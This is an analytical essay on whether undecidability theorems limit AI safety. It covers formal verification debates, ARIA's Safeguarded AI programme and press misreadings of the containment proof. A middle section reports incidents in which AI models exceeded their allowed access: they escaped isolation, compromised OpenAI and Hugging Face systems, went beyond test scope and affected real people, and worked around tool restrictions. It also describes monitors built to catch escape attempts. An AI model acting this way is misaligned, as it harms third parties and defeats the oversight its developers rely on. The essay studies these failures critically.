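They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later reduced failures to less than 0.4% per decade. They want AI developers to provide similar numbers.

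Tegmark and Omohundro make the stronger claim that provable safety is the only path to controllable AI. Part of their argument uses another of Gödel's theorems, the *completeness* theorem, which guarantees that a set of axioms proves every statement that is true in all structures satisfying them. They add that computers are finite, and infer that if a safety property has no proof, "there *must* be a way to violate it", which a powerful AI might find.

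This argument is correct for a finite computer that the axioms describe completely. Every true statement about what such a computer can do has a proof, but the only proof may be an impossibly long one that goes through all the computer's states. Failing to find a proof is therefore only weak evidence of a flaw. For an AI that acts on the world, the axioms leave a great deal out. If they don't prove that the AI is safe, it does harm in some possible world that fits the axioms, but that world need not be ours. The argument is a reason to be cautious about unproved systems, but it doesn't show that they are unsafe.

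### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that these programmes promise far more than anyone can deliver soon. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. Their proofs did not cover the physical landing, or even whether a transistor might be defective. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

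His other main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. He argues that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds likewise compares the request to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

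A commenter on Dickson's essay calls this a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues suggest guaranteeing only that a machine cannot make *certain* pathogens. The machine could check each order against a list, without simulating anyone. This is much more feasible, but it has the same weakness as a virus scanner, because a new pathogen would not be on the list. Dickson's criticism does apply to Tegmark and Omohundro, who want biochemical AI to produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans".

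Another commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives a software example of the same problem. A program might trigger an undiscovered bug in an online database by sending it a series of ordinary requests. Proving that the program never does this would require a description of every system it might reach, including any unknown bugs. By contrast, proving that the program itself resists attack mainly requires knowing about the program.

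*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple's colleague Nora Ammann, answers several of these objections. She argues that a world model can be useful without being exact. For example, a model might correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its value. The model must allow for everything that could really happen, so that if none of the outcomes it allows is harmful, nothing harmful will happen.

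Such a model may allow too many possibilities. If a model of a chatbot's users includes every reaction a person could have, almost any answer might lead to harm, and the verifier will reject nearly everything. A commenter on Ammann's reply asks how anyone could build a suitable model of human psychology. Ammann's argument is much more convincing for temperatures and voltages than for persuasion.

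Ammann also rejects Dickson's contrast between proofs of perfect safety and mere estimates, because one can sometimes prove that the probability of a failure is at most 1%. A guarantee also doesn't always have to cover a long period. If a simple backup controller can return a machine to safety, the verifier may only need to show that the backup will still be able to do so after the next couple of steps. A run-time monitor can switch to the backup if events differ from the model's predictions.

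Another critic of Ammann's reply objects that such monitoring "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". But the guarantee holds only while the model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is. Ammann's approach still assumes that a safe fallback exists and that problems become visible in time.

Dickson's remaining practical objection is that a proof about a machine doesn't show that the machine in front of you matches the one in the proof. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine at all. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys, but people would still need a way to confirm that the hardware matched its design.

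None of these objections depends on undecidability. Omohundro mentions the halting problem in his reply to Dickson but dismisses it, arguing that "we don't need to verify general software" when we can design systems for verification. CSER gave the same answer to the containment proof.

### Verified software in 2026

Dickson and Omohundro also disagreed about how much AI would help. Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and he believed this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. Dickson agreed that AI would probably help with proofs, but doubted it would help enough with specifications and world models before the dangers arrived. The AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture showed that the experts' forecast for mathematics was, if anything, too cautious. But that proof started from a precise statement of what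 to prove, which most safety problems lack.

The largest public effort to apply these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*). Under Dalrymple, its first director, the programme planned to build a language and platform for world models, specifications and proofs, and to fund a separate team for the machine learning. ARIA (2025) explained in November that it had cancelled the second phase of the machine-learning work shortly before applications closed because Dalrymple now expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary capabilities anyway.

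Ammann has since become director. In 2026 ARIA announced a shift towards practical applications, probably beginning with cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA is also putting £22 million into eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. The projects' aims range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

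These are sensible places to start, because their specifications mostly concern the behaviour of machines, but the projects are still testing whether the approach works at this scale. The established example of verified systems software is seL4, the small core of an operating system, which people verified largely by hand. The original proof, completed in 2009, took about 200,000 lines to cover about 8,700 lines of C. With AI, this kind of work could take far less labour. A verified operating system could help keep an AI agent within its permissions, though the agent could still do harm within them.

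### What developers rely on instead

Developers of the most capable models have not proved them safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) recommends structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and says that "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

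OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release. A safety case can include a proof, but it can also rely on tests, barriers and monitoring. Several incidents that year showed how these can fail.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a more worrying case, in which models got past controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure,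 as well as systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In another test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately enabled internet access and asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This was partly a failure of specification, because the system allowed more than the testers intended. It was also a failure of alignment, to the extent that the model could tell what they intended. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in these tests.

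Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports less serious cases, some on US government websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and worked around restrictions on data and one of its tools. The flaw and the restrictions were problems of access, but the form is closer to a problem of specification, because permission to use a website does not specify which forms an agent may submit. Anthropic says the cases it identified had minimal real-world impact.

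Observation also failed when Anthropic's first search for incidents, through about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that included a case from January. The company found that case only after it came across the missing transcripts in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial filter flagged, and found no further cases as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a newer, real-time safeguard, a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier is a run-time monitor, but it has to recognise suspicious behaviour rather than a single named operation.

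These accounts come from the companies themselves, which have an interest in presenting failures as fixable, but there is no sign that undecidability caused any of the failures. A working barrier between the test environment and the internet would have prevented the four accidental connections, without anyone having to predict what Claude would do. Undecidability would have mattered if a developer had tried to build a checker that correctly judged every possible program, but none of these safeguards was designed to do that.

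## How the press, campaigners and policymakers use these proofs

People have cited undecidability in public arguments about AI for at least ten years. Some use the theorems to argue that governments should stop the development of superintelligence, some to argue that research on its safety is futile, and others to reassure readers that it will never arrive. All three arguments rely on premises that the theorems do not establish.

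### How the containment proof lost its qualifications

Jordan Pearson reported on the preprint by Alfonseca and colleagues for the online magazine Motherboard (2016) in the month they posted it. His account of the proof is slightly garbled. He explains that a guard would have to simulate the AI, which already simulates everything else, "and so we arrive at a paradox". But one universal machine can simulate another without paradox. The difficulty is that the guard cannot always tell whether the simulation will finish.

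Alfonseca told Pearson that the method is to show that one problem reduces to another, then apply what is known about the second problem to the first. Taken literally, this is the wrong way round for an impossibility proof. Checking whether a number is even reduces to the halting problem, because we can write a program that halts only on even numbers, yet it is easy to do. In the preprint, Alfonseca and colleagues correctly reduce the halting problem to the problem of recognising harm.

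Pearson was more careful about the consequences. He wrote that the result was theoretical and guaranteed nothing about the future, and that people might still make an algorithm behave properly from the start even if no other algorithm could predict it. CSER's reply made much the same point five years later. Alfonseca, however, told Pearson he believed that if superintelligence were possible, "it would not be feasible to make sure" that it never harmed anyone. That opinion goes well beyond a theorem about judging all programs.

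The revised paper, published in January 2021, was more cautious than the preprint, but the publicity was less cautious. The Max Planck Society, which runs the institute where two of the researchers worked, announced the result in a press release titled *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. The release omits the word "total" from "total containment", the remark about living with a small error rate, the assumption that the AI might run any program at all, and the term "halting problem".

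The press release also changes an important phrase. Alfonseca and colleagues wrote that no single algorithm can solve "an arbitrary instance" of the containment problem, but the press release states that no single algorithm can determine whether "an AI" would harm the world. Readers could easily take this to mean that nobody can check even one particular AI, which the theorem doesn't show.

In the press release, Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, says a containment algorithm might halt its own operations, and people would not know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI. He concludes that the algorithm would be unusable. It may be, but it would not be unsafe if it released the AI only after finishing its analysis, because the AI would stay locked up until then.

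TNW's *Containment algorithms won’t stop super-intelligent AI, scientists warn* (2021), published the next day, restored some of what the press release had left out by quoting the paper's abstract, including the assumption about running all programs and the term "strict containment". The report didn't explain either of these, though a reader who already understood them could have worked out the real claim.

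David Nield's article for ScienceAlert gave a different reason for the result, saying that people could control a superintelligence only by simulating it, and that they could not simulate something they were unable to comprehend. The proof doesn't rely on this reasoning, and the theorem would still hold if people understood every AI perfectly. A computer can run a program that nobody understands, and HaltHarm, the program at the centre of the proof, is two lines long and easy to understand.

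Nield kept one important qualification, that we can know whether some specific programs halt. Mind Matters' *Two Computer Doomsday Scenarios* omitted it when summarising his article in 2022. According to the summary, it is not logically possible to know whether "a computer program" will stop or loop forever. The five-line program that prints "Good morning." is a counterexample.

Lifewire introduced another mistake by reporting that controlling AI would take much more advanced technology than we have. Turing's theorem doesn't depend on the state of technology. The press release's claim that nobody could build the algorithm "in our current paradigm of computing" may have encouraged this mistake.

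### An old result that kept returning as news

ScienceAlert published Nield's article at least three times, with a different headline each time:

| Date | Headline |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | Calculations *Show* It'll Be Impossible to Control a Super-Intelligent AI |
| September 2022 | Researchers *Say* It'll Be Impossible to Control a Super-Intelligent AI |
| June 2023 | Calculations *Suggest* It'll Be Impossible to Control a Super-Intelligent AI |

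The italics are added. Mind Matters' *Researchers* (2021) preserves the first headline and part of the original text. The verb became weaker, but in 2023 Nield's answer to whether people could control a superintelligence was still "Almost definitely not." He did not mention the Cambridge reply from two years earlier.

Nield (2023), in *Calculations Suggest It'll Be Impossible to Control a Super-Intelligent AI*, also connected the proof with ChatGPT and with an open letter, signed by Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak among others, that called for a pause of at least six months in AI development. The proof fits poorly with the letter, whose signatories wanted developers to wait until they were confident that the risks would be manageable. If controlling a superintelligence were mathematically impossible, no amount of safety work could make its risks manageable.

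### Theorems as reassurance

Other writers found the story comforting. Lifeboat Foundation's *Superintelligent AI May Be Impossible to Control; That’s the Good News* (2021) says that, by at least one estimate, the danger is many decades away. That estimate cannot have come from the proof, which does not show when the danger would arrive.

Mind Matters, a website that promotes "human exceptionalism", used the story to cast doubt on superintelligence itself. Its 2022 article asks why we should believe that people can build a computer far beyond human comprehension. This is a fair question about Nield's version, which added the claim that the AI would be incomprehensible, but the proof doesn't assume that.

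InternetUA's *Межа суперінтелекту* ("The limit of superintelligence", September 2026) makes a bolder claim. It argues that artificial general intelligence would be a computing system, so it could not solve the halting problem, and that this refutes the idea of a technological singularity. The Ukrainian site took the story from the news agency RBC-Ukraine, which had taken it from the science website Futura.

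The article describes the singularity as the belief that self-learning machines will eventually solve every problem. Turing's theorem refutes that belief, but the self-improvement that Good described requires only machines that are better than people at designing machines. The reassurance therefore depends on the extra premise that a machine must be all-knowing before it can surpass us.

The same article uses Rice's theorem to reach a more alarming conclusion, that nobody can build an AI that fully checks another AI and guarantees its safety in all conditions. This is true only if the same checking method must work for every AI. The article's reassurance does little to offset this warning, because a machine can be dangerous without being omniscient.

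### A new study from 1953

In October 2026 another Ukrainian site published *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически*, or "The impossibility of creating absolutely safe AI has been proved mathematically". The article attributes this claim to a study in the *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society*, but doesn't give the study's authors, title or date. It then cites Rice's theorem of 1953. The study is very probably Rice's own paper, which appeared in that journal in 1953, two years before anyone used the phrase "artificial intelligence".

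Much of the article must have come from elsewhere, since it also covers a quantum search algorithm from 1996. It presents two barriers to safe AI. The first is the time needed to solve problems such as finding the shortest route through a number of cities. The article estimates that trying every order would take 77 years for 20 cities and 8.4 quadrillion years for 30. The second barrier is Rice's theorem.

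These figures are correct for a computer that tries a billion routes per second, but trying every route is a bad method. Michael Held and Richard Karp published a better one in 1962, which always finds the shortest route and needs roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps for n cities. At a billion steps per second, that takes under half a second for 20 cities and about 16 minutes for 30. The time still grows exponentially, so large problems remain hard in the worst case, but a large number of possible routes does not by itself show that a problem is hard.

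The article's safety example is even less convincing. In it, checking six parameters with ten settings each means analysing a million combinations, which would take a thousandth of a second at a billion combinations per second.

The article concludes that scientists have given up on full mathematical guarantees and rely on limited tests. Most developers do rely on tests, but researchers on ARIA's projects are still pursuing proofs.

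### Yampolskiy and the case for a pause

Yampolskiy has also taken his impossibility arguments to general readers, though he has not always drawn the same policy from them. In February 2023, Barten and Yampolskiy warned in *Why Uncontrollable AI Looks More Likely Than Ever* of a trade-off between an AI's capability and people's ability to control it. They asked companies to employ more safety researchers, because they thought there were only about 100. They also wanted experts to look urgently into technical safety and international regulation, but did not ask for a ban.

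By August, Yampolskiy was calling for a pause. In the magazine *Nautilus*, he and Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, claimed that the control problem is demonstrably unsolvable. They argued that controlling a superintelligence requires people to explain its choices, predict them, and verify the explanations and predictions. In their view, none of this can be done with certainty, and anything less is unacceptable when the stakes are so high. They said they would support OpenAI if it stopped developing more powerful models and put all its resources into aligning AIs with limited capabilities.

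Like the arguments in Yampolskiy's technical papers, this one depends on the demand for certainty. Without that demand, the case for a pause depends on how large the remaining risk is. The argument also doesn't quite support a pause, which makes sense if the time might be useful. If the problem has no solution, the argument supports a permanent ban on the systems concerned.

Hunt went further in a Scientific American opinion piece, *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. He cites a 2022 paper by Yampolskiy as showing that the control problem can't be solved. He argues that every safeguard will have some small hole and a superintelligence will find it, so safety work only encourages companies to carry on. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, told him that nothing in the real world is perfect, but that some things are "good enough" and others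 are not.

Yampolskiy thought safety research might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1% to 2%. Hunt thought the change was more likely to be from one in a trillion to two in a trillion.

In both estimates, the research doubles the chance of success, but the absolute gains are very different. If 8 billion lives were at stake, an extra percentage point would save 80 million on average, while an extra chance of one in a trillion would save less than a hundredth of one life. Dismissing safety research as futile requires an estimate closer to Hunt's, and no theorem about computation provides one. Hunt's other argument, that the research gives companies an excuse to continue, is about how companies behave.

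### What campaigners for a ban rely on

The campaign group ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, but it doesn't base its main appeal on a theorem. Its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, relies on experts who consider the risk of extinction comparable to that of nuclear war. In an August 2026 post on the group's blog, *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, Bilge (2026) pointed to a report that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for judging whether its models were too dangerous. The company had just said it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of them. A month later, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

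These arguments could be wrong, but a flaw in the containment proof would not affect them. Evidence can also support or undermine their premises, such as those about how dangerous the models are and how well companies manage them.

Some arguments for a ban require superintelligence to be predictable in some respects. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the book's website, argues that we cannot predict the moves of Stockfish, a leading chess program, but can easily predict that it will beat us. If Rice's theorem made every statement about an advanced AI's behaviour unknowable, nobody could justify the prediction that it would be lethal.

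Calls for a ban have also reached the US Senate. Tangermann (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Proposes Banning Superintelligent AI and Imprisoning Developers for 20 Years*, reported on one senator's proposal in September. According to Landymore (2026), in *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control*, two of the researchers known as the godfathers of AI called instead, in a letter the following month, for an international body to set containment measures. They evidently think containment is worth attempting, despite five years of headlines about its impossibility.

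### What the law asks for

Legislators have so far asked AI companies for much less than a mathematical proof that their models are safe. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and test their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements.

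Undecidability therefore doesn't excuse companies from complying with these laws. A company can test its own model and report what went wrong without a method for judging every possible program. But complying doesn't make a model safe, since the tests may miss something.

Hunt and Yampolskiy want a stricter rule that would require companies to provide positive proof of safety before releasing a product. If "proof" had its mathematical meaning, the rule would effectively ban advanced AI for now, mainly because nobody can yet define harm precisely enough to prove anything about it. If it meant strong evidence, as it does when regulators approve a medicine, some products might pass. Regulators would then have to decide how much evidence is enough, and computability theory cannot help them with that.
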